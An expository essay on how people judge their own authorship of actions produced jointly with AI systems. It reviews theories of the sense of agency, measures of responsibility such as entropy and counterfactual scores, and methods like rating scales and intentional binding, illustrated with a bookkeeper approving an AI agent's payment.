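# How people judge their own authorship of actions produced jointly with AI systems

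## What it means to judge an action as one's own

When a person and an AI system produce an action together, the person forms an authorship judgement, which is a view of how far the action was their own doing. Psychologists study this judgement as part of the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People over-claim when they judge their share in a result to be larger than their actual contribution, and under-claim when they judge it to be smaller. Their actual contribution is what they did to bring the result about, as established by evidence other than their own report.

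Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user) to pay the month's invoices. The agent reads the invoices, looks up a supplier's bank details, fills in an amount and displays a one-line summary above a button marked "Approve". The bookkeeper reads the summary and clicks the button. The agent sends the money, but the account number is wrong, and two days later the supplier rings to ask where the payment is. The bookkeeper could honestly describe the payment as their own act ("I paid them on Tuesday") or as the agent's ("the system sent it to the wrong account").

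### Five questions about one payment

Everyday speech uses the same few words for causing a result, controlling it, feeling in control of it, claiming it and being responsible for it.

The click was a cause of the payment, since no money would have moved without it. But the agent's draft and the supplier's invoice were causes too, so being a cause can amount to very little. Control requires more than being a cause: a person controls a feature of a result to the extent that the feature would have been different if they had wanted it to be. The bookkeeper controlled whether a payment went out. If the screen neither displayed the account number nor let her edit it, she had no control over where the money went, even though her click helped cause it to go there.

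People can feel in control even when they have no control. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives the example of "placebo buttons" at many pedestrian crossings in New York, where a timer changes the lights but people still press the button without noticing that it does nothing. Moore also describes St. Louis cab drivers whom a sociologist watched playing dice in the 1960s. They threw hard when they needed a high number and gently for a low one.

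A claim of authorship is a belief or statement, and it depends on more than experience. The bookkeeper may have felt nothing as she clicked and still list the settled invoices among her week's work, or she may have felt fully in charge and still blame the software when the supplier calls. Responsibility depends on her role, what she knew and what she could have checked. If verifying account numbers was her job, she may have to answer for an error that she could not correct on the approval screen. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the opposite worry, that harm comes about through a machine and no person seems fairly answerable for it.

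An investigator who asks "Did you make this payment?" is asking several questions at once, including whether the person caused the payment and whether they had control over it. If the person truthfully answers yes, meaning only that they caused it, the investigator can mistake this for an admission that they had control.

### Feeling and judgement

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) separates two levels within the sense of agency. In the feeling of agency, a person registers automatically, without belief or reflection, whether they are the one acting. Researchers usually infer this feeling from indirect measures such as intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. The judgement of agency is an explicit belief about who acted. It builds on the feeling but also draws on context, background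 beliefs and social norms.

People's feeling of having produced an outcome can disagree with their judgement about whether they did. Moore describes someone who acts alone in a room and gets an unexpected result. The surprise counts against any feeling of having produced it, but the person may still conclude that they did, since nobody else was there. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists reported errors according to what the screen showed, but their fingers slowed only after errors they had really made, whether or not these had been corrected. Typing speed was therefore a better guide to who had made an error than the typists' reports were. With spoken or typed commands, people can judge that they caused an outcome without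 showing the matching feeling. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found this in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* when people gave a computer a specific, meaningful instruction.

Theories of how the sense of agency arises divide in much the same way. Some base it on how people control their movements and others on how people reason about causes, and the two groups of theories make different predictions about a person who works with a machine.

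### The comparator model

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls the body. In Moore's account, a person starts with a goal, such as putting a finger on a button. The brain turns the goal into a motor command and sends it to the muscles. A copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts where the finger will be and what the person will see and feel. The brain then compares the prediction with the actual sensations, and the person has a sense of agency only if they match. The same mechanism helps explain why people cannot tickle themselves, since the brain predicts the touch and dampens the sensation.

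The comparator model works well for the finger and less obviously for the payment. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, argue that most studies conflate a narrow sense of agency, over one's movements, with a broad one, over events in the surroundings. The evidence for the comparator comes from the narrow kind, but in their view the standard experiments study only the broad kind. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) likewise finds support for a comparator for the body, but leaves open whether copies of motor commands can predict more distant events. It is also unclear how the model explains the positive experience of having done something, since a perfect match leaves a prediction error of zero and therefore no signal.

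If the model is right, people should under-claim whenever a machine makes the sensations differ from what the movement predicted, for example by adding a delay or correcting the path of the hand. This can happen even when the correction is an improvement and the person's command produced most of the movement. People should over-claim when the machine's contribution happens to match the prediction, because nothing in the sensations then reveals the machine's part. For the bookkeeper, the model implies a good match for the click and the change on the screen, but no feeling either of authorship or of its absence for money arriving in a distant account.

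Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) challenge these predictions in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*. They propose that the brain compares the outcome directly with the goal, without forecasting the outcome from the movement. In two preregistered experiments with sixteen people each, participants aimed a pen at a target with their arm under a cloak and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour. Their ratings followed the colour and depended little on whether the hand had reached the target. In the first experiment, the data favoured the goal-based account by a factor of more than 10¹¹⁶.

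The second experiment included wider misses. At the widest misses in the main analysis, agreement between feedback and movement began to matter, but its estimated effect was little more than a third of the effect of reaching the goal (6.85 versus 19.21).

Schreiner and colleagues concede that they cannot separate their explanation from a simpler one, that people like to take credit for successes. Under either explanation, a system that reliably delivers what users want should lead them to over-claim authorship, however poor their own input was, which matters to anyone who builds or oversees such a system. If a machine helpfully corrects a clumsy movement, the comparator model predicts that the person will feel less agency than if they had achieved the same success without the correction, while the goal-based model predicts that the correction will make no difference.

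### Apparent mental causation

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley argued that people cannot directly observe how their actions come about. They infer it, much as they infer that one billiard ball has moved another. A person experiences an act as willed when a thought about it comes shortly before the act (priority), the thought fits the act (consistency), and no other cause is apparent (exclusivity). In their example, you think that a certain tree branch is about to move on a windless day, and it does. If this happens again, you begin to feel that you are moving the branch. You would not feel this if the branch had moved before you thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if you had noticed a lumberjack at work.

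Their experiment tested priority. Each of fifty-one students was paired with a confederate posing as a fellow student. With their fingertips on a board attached to a computer mouse, the two moved a cursor together in slow circles over a picture of some fifty toys. Every half minute or so they stopped, and each marked on a line how far they had intended the stop, from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 per cent ("I intended to make the stop"). Over headphones the student heard single words, supposedly as a mild distraction. The confederate left most stops to the student, but on four trials followed secret instructions to steer the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before that stop, or 1 second after it.

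The students rated the forced stops as 52 per cent intended on average. Ratings were higher when the word had come 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it had come 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether hearing a toy's name might have led the students to move the cursor towards it. On the free stops, the cursor stopped 7.60 centimetres from a toy whose name the student had just heard, against 7.83 centimetres when the word matched nothing on the screen, a difference well within chance. They took this as a sign that the students had not contributed to the forced stops. The data are limited, however, because the confederate could not always force the stop. Each timing yielded only 27 to 40 valid ratings, and only eight students had valid ratings for all four.

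The students rated their intention at 56 per cent for the free stops, which their partner had left to them. This was barely higher than their rating for the forced stops, which their partner had made. If the ratings are taken as claims of authorship, the students claimed too much for the forced stops and too little for the free ones.

*Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) examined people's sense of control over actions they plainly had not performed. Each participant wore a smock and stood before a mirror with their arms hidden at their sides. A helper stood behind them and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's own would have been. The hands then carried out 26 instructions, such as waving hello or giving the OK sign. Sixteen participants heard each instruction over headphones as the helper received it, and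 seventeen heard nothing. Participants rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how far they had willed them to move. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who heard the instructions averaged 3.00, and the others averaged 2.05.

A second experiment, with 137 students, added a group who heard the wrong instructions. They felt no more control than those who heard none (1.77 and 1.74, against 2.46 with the right instructions). The experimenters also had the helper snap a rubber band on one wrist and measured the participant's skin sweat response. After the session of movements, the response persisted only in people who had heard the right instructions. It did not correlate with the control they reported, so it is weak evidence that felt control produced it. In a third experiment, with 123 students, instructions 3 seconds early raised felt control to 2.55, while instructions 3 seconds late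 left it at 1.71, about the same as with no instructions. Participants who tapped their legs during the movements, which kept them from quietly copying them, still reported somewhat more control than those without a preview, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Wegner concluded from such results that the experience of consciously willing an action is an illusion. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, replies first that the effects are small. No group in the mirror experiments averaged above 3 out of 7, and by his reading the well-timed word raised ratings in the cursor experiment only from about 45 to about 60 per cent. The participants felt a little more control than they otherwise would have, which is far from believing that they had performed the action.

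Nahmias also doubts that the three conditions are either sufficient or necessary. A patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks had lost the sense of her body's position and learned to move by watching her limbs. Her intentions preceded and matched her movements, which had no other apparent cause, yet her normal sense of agency did not return. Musicians and athletes feel that well-rehearsed movements are their own, even though no particular thought precedes them. Nahmias also argues that to call an experience illusory, one has to identify what it represents as true and show that this is false. Evidence that people are sometimes wrong about why they acted does not show that their intentions never cause what they do.

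Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, questions what the students in the cursor experiment were mistaken about. Two people had their hands on one board, each pushing and yielding in turn. When asked how far they had intended a stop, students may have been estimating how much their own hand had contributed, which is hard to tell when the partner might only have been going along. On this reading, they misjudged their hand's share in a joint movement, and that error is irrelevant to whether thoughts cause actions.

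Reimer similarly discusses an example from Wegner. Wegner once stood at an arcade machine moving the joystick, thinking he was steering a little monkey over barrels, until he found that the machine was only running its demonstration. He had moved the joystick but was wrong about its effect on the screen. These replies seem to me enough reason to set aside the claim about free will. The experiments are still nearly as useful without it, because people who share control with a machine make just this sort of mistake about how much they contributed and what effect they had.

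The three conditions also explain under-claiming. Wegner and Wheatley report a study in which students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with a confederate's fingers on top of theirs, and tried to sense the confederate's answers to easy questions. The students' answers were correct 87 per cent of the time. The confederate could not hear the questions, so the knowledge must have been the students' own, but they credited the confederate with 37 per cent of the influence because the confederate was a plausible alternative source of the answers. In *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, Vlek, van Acken and colleagues (2014) expect brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device, to produce both over-claiming, which they call an illusion of control, and under-claiming, which they call automatism.

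Under this theory, the summary line above the button can affect whether the bookkeeper judges the payment to be her own action. The line makes her think of the payment a second or two before it goes out, and that thought will match the payment because the agent wrote the line to describe what it was about to do. If the agent's work stays out of sight, all three conditions hold, and the theory predicts that she will over-claim authorship. It predicts that she will under-claim if the agent has a name and a voice and narrates its steps, or if she gave a standing instruction weeks ago and was thinking of something else when the payment went out.

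### Cue integration

Synofzik and colleagues find both accounts incomplete. An inference made after the fact would come too late to help steer a movement in progress. It also seems to require concepts, although even crickets can distinguish sensations they have produced themselves from others. The comparator cannot explain why people can feel control over a stranger's hands when their own arms are still and they have issued no motor command. The ratings of control in the mirror experiments were low, however, so the experiments show only that other evidence can add something when motor evidence is missing. Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain uses every available cue to authorship, from before and after the action, and weights each by how reliable it is at the time.

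The idea comes from research on perception, which has a formula for it. Let x₁ and x₂ be two estimates of the same quantity, here one's own share in a result, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The best combined estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁. As an invented example, suppose a person estimates their share at 0.2 from their movements and at 0.9 from the success of the result. If the movement estimate has a variance of 1 and the outcome estimate a variance of 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.34. If the variances are swapped, the combined estimate is 0.76, even though the person's contribution is the same.

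Experiments support a mixture of prediction and after-the-fact inference. Moore describes a study in which pressing a key produced a tone with high or low probability. When the tone was likely, the key press showed intentional binding even on trials without a tone, which suggests that prediction produced it. When the tone was less likely, binding appeared only if the tone sounded, so the outcome must have shaped the experience afterwards. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 binding studies with a separate analysis of 48 brain-imaging studies, concludes that motor and non-motor processes both contribute.

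The theory's flexibility is also its weakness, because when a test goes against the comparator, a defender can always say that the brain gave motor prediction no weight. Schreiner and colleagues ask what result would then count against the theory.

Cues from movement should weigh very little when someone clicks "Approve". The finger moves the same way for a correct payment and a wrong one, whatever the amount, so the movement shows only that a click took place. The person then has to judge their authorship from other evidence. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on how magicians steer a spectator's choice, lists some of it: how easily the choice came, whether the result fits the choice, whether the person reached their goal, and how plausible it is that they were the cause. A large green button makes the choice easy, and if the agent usually gets things right, the person usually reaches their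 goal.

The theory therefore predicts that, for the same click, the bookkeeper will over-claim authorship when all goes well and under-claim it when the supplier calls to complain. An investigator who interviews her after the error does so when she is expected to claim the least authorship, even if she has no wish to avoid blame.

### The order of the work

None of these theories can show from a person's report alone that the report is mistaken. A bookkeeper who rates her control over a payment at 80 out of 100 may be right if she could see and edit every field, but badly wrong if she could only press a button. Anyone checking such a judgement therefore first establishes the person's actual contribution, using records and tests that do not depend on what the person remembers or believes, and then measures separately what the person feels and what they claim.

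The difference between what a person contributed and what they claim as their own gives the direction and rough size of the error. Knowing which errors are typical of the system then helps, because assisted movement, brain-computer interfaces, instructions to a machine and co-written text each produce their own. The next questions are what the person should answer for and how to design the approval step so that the person approving an action can see and change it.

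## Finding out what the person actually contributed

Researchers who need a benchmark for authorship judgements can run an experiment that fixes how much the person and the machine each contribute. In a working system, they can log what each put in. When both influenced the same decision, researchers can also calculate the person's share from a model of how the decision was made.

### Experiments and logs

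Experiments give the firmest benchmark because the experimenter decides in advance who does what. When Logan and Crump inserted errors into typists' text, they knew the typists had not made them. Researchers who study brain-computer interfaces similarly have the system fabricate a success and present it as the user's own, so any user who claims to have caused it is over-claiming. The benchmark is less reliable when the experimenter's control is incomplete. If a student's hand sometimes helped Wegner and Wheatley's confederate stop the cursor, a rating of 52 per cent is less wrong than it looks.

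Outside the laboratory, nobody fixes each party's share of the contribution, so an analyst has to start from records. For the bookkeeper's misdirected payment, a useful log would contain the supplier's invoice, the agent's draft, what the screen displayed, which fields she could edit, what she opened or changed, and the payment that left the bank. Without any mathematics, the log can show whether the wrong account number was already in the draft, whether the screen displayed it, and whether she changed the amount. An approval without edits is harder to interpret, because the log can show that she opened the invoice but not whether she compared the numbers. With a long run of approvals, the analyst can work out how well the agent's advice predicts what she does.

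### The entropy measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the person's contribution. They use "responsibility" to mean only the person's causal contribution, not their duties or their legal or moral responsibility. In their model, the person and the system each gather information, analyse it and select an action, and each can use the other's results. The system's design determines how the two selections combine into the action that takes effect. The person's responsibility is the share of the variation in outcomes that the system's part in this process does not explain.

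The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is before anyone knows it. If an outcome Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows R, the system's advice. In the full model, R covers everything the system measured, inferred and recommended. The human share is

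Resp(Z) = H(Z|R) / H(Z).

It is 0 if the advice completely determines the outcome and 1 if the advice gives no information about it.

Suppose an agent recommends paying half of all invoices and holding the other half, and the bookkeeper has the final word. She overrides 5 per cent of the recommendations to pay and 5 per cent of the recommendations to hold. Overall she still pays half the invoices, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the advice can predict her decision with 95 per cent confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she overrides 20 per cent of each kind of recommendation, it is about 0.72. The share is much larger than the rate of overrides, so a share of 0.29 does not mean that she decided 29 per cent of the cases.

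Douer and Meyer also calculated what share a perfectly rational person would take. They measure how well a person or system can tell two kinds of case apart by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average readings for the two kinds, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the person or system cannot tell them apart at all. In their example, an operator has the final word on every target that a weapon system identifies, but a rational operator follows the better source. The operator's share therefore falls below 20 per cent once the system's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is very close to zero beyond three times. But if the system's designers weighed false alarms and misses very differently from the operator, the operator's share can rise to between 40 and 50 per cent, even when the system's d′ is three times the operator's.

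The score does not measure effort or quality. A bookkeeper who flips a coin for each invoice scores 1, because the agent's advice does not help to predict her decisions. One who checks every invoice thoroughly and nearly always finds the agent right scores near 0. A bookkeeper who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends also scores near 0, because her decisions are just as predictable. The calculation also requires many decisions made under stable conditions. If the bookkeeper is still learning, or grows tired, Douer and Meyer advise repeating it at different times to see whether the score settles.

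A person's score depends on which outcome the analyst chooses. Suppose the agent recommends payment every time, each time to one of 64 equally likely accounts, and the bookkeeper refuses 5 per cent of the payments regardless of the account. If the outcome is whether a payment goes out, she scores 1, because the advice never varies and all the variation comes from her. If the outcome is which account receives money, if any, the total entropy is about 5.99 bits. Her refusals account for 0.29 bits, so her share is about 0.05. The clicks are the same in both calculations, so a score can be interpreted only if the analyst states which outcome it refers to.

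### Whether a refusal would have changed the outcome

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern score a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome. Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0. Otherwise, the score is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that person's act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so each of those voters scores 1.

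An approver whose refusal would have stopped the action scores 1, because nothing else would have had to change. If two clerks both clicked "Approve", each scores 1/2 if either click was enough to release the payment, and 1 if the system required both. The scores are not shares of a whole, so the agent that drafted the bookkeeper's payment also scores 1 if there would have been no payment without the draft.

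The two measures can therefore give opposite results for the same approval. A bookkeeper who approves whatever the agent recommends has an entropy share of 0 across the year, yet scores 1 for each payment she could have stopped. Chockler and Halpern's measure holds the rest of the situation fixed and changes her act, even to a refusal she never gave. The entropy measure uses only her actual decisions over many cases and compares them with what the advice alone would predict. The entropy share is useful to an overseer who wants to know whether the bookkeeper's approvals make any difference to the pattern of payments, while the counterfactual score is useful to an investigator who wants to know whether she could have prevented a particular payment.

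Douer and Meyer object that the counterfactual measure applies only to a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over future cases. This is a good reason for designers not to rely on it, but an investigator usually knows the actions and the outcome. Some evidence also suggests that people's own judgements resemble the measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the responsibility of individuals in groups that had counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the judgements better than a simple counterfactual test or the size of each individual's counting error. A bookkeeper who says "that payment was mine" may therefore be right about her power to stop it, but she over-claims if she means that her judgement shaped the year's payments.

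Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Likewise, if the bookkeeper reasonably believed that one payment in 500 goes to a wrong account, her blame for the misdirected payment is 0.002, although her responsibility is 1. Her blame would be far higher if the analyst based it on what she would have known after a check that her job required.

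Another comparison is with the person working alone. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They compare the probability of an error under this arrangement with the probability if the person decided every case. They call an error avoidable if the person alone would not have made it, and inevitable if the person would have made it anyway. To estimate the overall difference, a firm could have bookkeepers process comparable invoices without the agent. Whether a single error was avoidable is much less certain, because it depends on what that bookkeeper would have done with that invoice.

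### Scoring a single event

After an accident, the counterfactual score may be too coarse, because every approver with a working veto gets a 1. An analyst also can't calculate an entropy share, because a single event provides no frequencies. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes measuring how much of the relevant information came from the person and how reasonable the person's action was.

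In their example, a person and an alert system both examine an item that may be a "signal", such as a fault. One item in five is a signal. The system raises an alert, which by itself would make the probability of a signal 72 per cent. The person's observation alone would make it 1 per cent. Combining the two correctly gives a probability of about 8 per cent.

The information share compares how far this combined estimate lies from what the system's evidence alone would suggest and from what the person's evidence alone would suggest:

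share = D(combined, system only) / [D(combined, system only) + D(combined, person only)].

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the combined estimate is much closer to the person's, and the person's share is 79 per cent.

Reasonableness is e^(V_chosen − V_best), where V is an action's expected value, so the best available action scores 1. The person in the example rejected the alert, and the item turned out to be a signal. But with the payoffs Douer and Meyer assumed, rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting had an expected value of −8.4, so the rejection scores 1 despite the bad result.

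The information share handles careful agreement better than the entropy measure does. If the person's own evidence supports the same probabilities as the system's, the share is 0.5, and if all the evidence came from the system, it is 0. Two bookkeepers who approved the same payment would score differently if only one of them could see the account number. But the calculation assumes that people combine evidence perfectly. It measures the contribution the person's information should have made, so someone who saw the number and ignored it gets the same score as someone who weighed it.

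For text, a single product can be enough, because a language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, compare how surprising the model finds a finished text y with and without the person's input x:

share = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y), where I(y) = −log p(y) and I(y|x) = −log p(y|x).

If a text carries 400 bits of surprise without the prompt and 100 bits with it, the person's share is 0.75. To test the measure, Xie and colleagues had models polish a complete text or write one from a summary, a title or only a subject. The scores fell in that order. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the measure on 95.93 per cent of them. However, the researchers had left out pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other, which were probably the hardest to judge. The method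 needs a record of the input and proof that it was the person's own, because a student who pastes in someone else's essay and asks for a polish would score very high.

### How self-ratings compare with the benchmark

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compare the share of responsibility a rational person would have taken, the share participants took, and the share they thought they had taken. Sixty students played quality-control workers who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. An automated system showed its verdict as a red or green light. The researchers varied how much the heights of sound and defective items overlapped, so that half the students had a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and half had 2.3. Each student classified 100 items with a weak system (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′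 of 2.3), and the first 50 with each system were mainly for practice.

After using each system, the students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7, for example that they had relied more on the system than on their own ability. The researchers combined three of these ratings so that a high score meant a large contribution by the student. In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two strong systems, one of which raised far more alarms than the other. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, later repeated the task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair did the task while the other watched.

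| Participants | Person's d′ | System | Optimal share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 students | 1 | weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 60 students | 1 | strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 60 students | 2.3 | weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 60 students | 2.3 | strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 30 students | 1 | strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 30 students | 1 | strong, many alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
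| 30 pairs (workers) | 1 | weak | 69% | 81% | 4.5 |
| 30 pairs (workers) | 1 | strong | 12% | 49% | 2.5 |

Students with a d′ of 1 contributed 43 to 49 per cent when a strong system with few false alarms helped them, although the optimum was 12 per cent. Their extra contribution made the results worse. In the first experiment, these students and the system together reached a d′ of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

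Across the six conditions of the 2019 experiments, average self-ratings correlated at 0.94 with average measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately. The correlation shows only that groups who contributed more tended to give higher ratings. A rating of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way up the scale. If read as 25 per cent, it would understate the measured share of 46 per cent and overstate the optimal share of 12 per cent. The measured share is the right benchmark here because it reflects what the students did, but there is no good reason to read agreement with a statement as a percentage. The averages may also hide large errors by individuals.

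The ratings seem to have depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Douer and Meyer analysed how the experimental conditions could have affected self-ratings. In the first experiment, half of the indirect effect ran through the students' opinion of the system's ability and a little over a quarter through their measured share. In the second, the figures were about three quarters and a little under a quarter. The analysis is correlational, and one of the three statements was that the student could have performed similarly without the system, which is close to asking how good the system was. Even so, an analyst should be wary when people report a smaller contribution after an upgrade, because they may only have noticed that the system improved. The students learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas the bookkeeper heard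 about her error two days later.

Watching someone work does not give a reliable benchmark either. The observers in the 30 pairs rated the worker's contribution at 4.2 with the weak system and 3.1 with the strong one, a smaller difference than the workers reported. At the end, both groups rated which system the worker had relied on more, using a seven-point scale. Workers averaged 6.2, clearly indicating the strong system, while observers averaged 5.0, only slightly in its favour. The workers made a different mistake, rating the weak system's ability to detect defects below their own although the researchers had made the two equal.

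## Measuring how much authorship the person feels and claims

Testers can ask the bookkeeper directly what she thinks she contributed, but she may work out an answer on the spot instead of reporting something she had already felt. Moore points out that people are barely aware of their own agency while they act, far less than they are aware of what they see. Testers therefore have reason to word the question carefully and, where they can, to add a measure that does not rely on her opinion.

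### Yes or no

The quickest measure is to ask after each event, "Did you cause that?" This works when the event had a single author. Every error that Logan and Crump's typists saw came from either the typist or the computer, so each answer was right or wrong. The question works badly for the misdirected payment, because the bookkeeper released it but did not choose the account, so neither yes nor no is clearly right.

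Even when each action has a single author, a tester has to include actions that the machine produced alone. Suppose one user claims 90 per cent of her own actions and 60 per cent of the machine's, while another claims 40 per cent of his own and 10 per cent of the machine's. They are equally good at telling the two kinds of action apart, with a d′ of 1.03 each, but she is biased towards claiming actions and he is biased against it. If the test had included only their own actions, she would have scored 90 per cent and he would have scored 40, and her bias would have looked like greater accuracy.

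### Rating scales

Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, had 78 people press a key to sound tones and asked them, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very much"), the average answer was 6.99 when the tone always came 50 milliseconds after the key press, and 5.90 in another task where the delay varied between 200 and 1,200 milliseconds. The key press produced the tone every time in both tasks, but the longer and less regular delay made people less sure that it did.

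Confidence ratings also don't measure what share of an action people credit to themselves. The bookkeeper may be completely confident that her click released the payment and still think that the agent did nearly all the work. Ratings of intention or responsibility, such as those collected by Wegner and Wheatley and by Schreiner and colleagues, don't measure that share either.

To measure what share of authorship people claim, a tester has to ask for it directly, for example "How much of the choice of account was yours, from 0 (none of it) to 100 (all of it)?" The tester should ask about the agent's share in a separate question. If the two answers must add up to 100, people cannot say that both contributions were indispensable, a view that may well be correct on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

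Ratings also reflect factors unrelated to the person's contribution. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, a 2021 review, warns of hindsight bias and of demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants.

### Ownership questionnaires

A questionnaire measures the judgement with several statements, such as "This report feels like mine", "I would put my name to it" and "I decided what it would say". Averaging the responses makes the result depend less on how any one statement is worded, but these three statements are about different things. A minister may feel that a speech is hers and gladly put her name to it, even though an aide wrote every sentence. She over-claims only if she also says that she wrote it. The tester should therefore score statements about attachment separately from statements about who wrote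 or decided what, and compare only the statements about writing and deciding with the record.

Questionnaires about a person's general sense of control can't replace measures of how much authorship the person feels over a particular action. Dewey and Knoblich also gave their participants a locus-of-control questionnaire, which measures how much people believe they control what happens to them. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with the two ratings of the tones (−0.005 and 0.02).

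### Source-memory tests

For text and ideas, a tester can wait and then test source memory, which is memory for where something came from. The person reads sentences one at a time and says whether each was their own, the AI's or new. Suppose a report contains 20 sentences by the person and 20 by the AI, and the tester mixes in 20 that appeared in neither. The person claims 18 of their own sentences, 6 of the AI's and 2 of the new ones. They have claimed 24 of the report's 40 sentences, or 60 per cent, although they wrote only half. Their claims to 2 new sentences suggest that they sometimes guess. If they guessed at the same rate about the AI's sentences, guessing would account for about 2 of the 6 false claims.

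Each answer is right or wrong, so nobody has to interpret a scale. But the test measures only what the person remembers when asked. Someone who knew on Monday that the AI had written a sentence may claim it on Friday, and a tester who asks only on Friday cannot tell whether the person forgot or was mistaken from the start. Sentences that the AI drafted and the person reworked have two authors, so the tester needs to decide how to score them before the test begins.

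### Intentional binding with the Libet clock

Intentional binding avoids asking who did what. People report only when things happened, and researchers infer the feeling of agency from their errors.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced the measure in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, using a Libet clock, a dial with a single hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. Nine people pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In separate blocks, they heard a tone and reported its time in the same way. The two kinds of block gave each person's usual error for each event alone. In the paired condition, the key press set off the tone 250 milliseconds later, and people reported the time of one or the other. The shift is the error for an event in the paired condition minus the error for the same event alone.

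For comparison, the researchers sent a magnetic pulse into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. The pulse made the hand twitch, and the tone followed. They also aimed the pulse at another area, where it produced a click but no movement. The errors below are averages in milliseconds, and a minus sign means people placed the event too early.

| First event | Its error alone | With tone | Shift | Tone's error alone | After first event | Shift |
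|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 6 | 21 | +15 | 15 | −31 | −46 |
| Induced twitch | 83 | 56 | −27 | 15 | 46 | +31 |
| Click only | 32 | 25 | −7 | 15 | 7 | −8 |

The change in the perceived gap is the tone's shift minus the first event's shift. The gap shrank by 61 milliseconds for the voluntary key press (−46 − 15 = −61) and grew by 58 milliseconds for the induced twitch (31 − (−27) = 58). It hardly changed for the click.

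These are group averages, and a single person's score is much less certain. Individual judgements typically varied by around 70 milliseconds from trial to trial. With 40 trials per block, the average for one block has a standard error of about 11 milliseconds. A binding score combines four of these averages, so its standard error is about 22 milliseconds. A tester could hardly use one person's scores to tell whether a bookkeeper feels more agency with one approval screen than with another.

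The size of the shift also depends on the delay between the key press and the tone. In a second experiment with twelve students, Haggard and colleagues found that the perceived time of the tone shifted by 97 milliseconds at a delay of 250 milliseconds, by 35 milliseconds at a delay of 450, and by 11 milliseconds at a delay of 650. When they mixed the delays unpredictably, the shift was 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and absent at the others.

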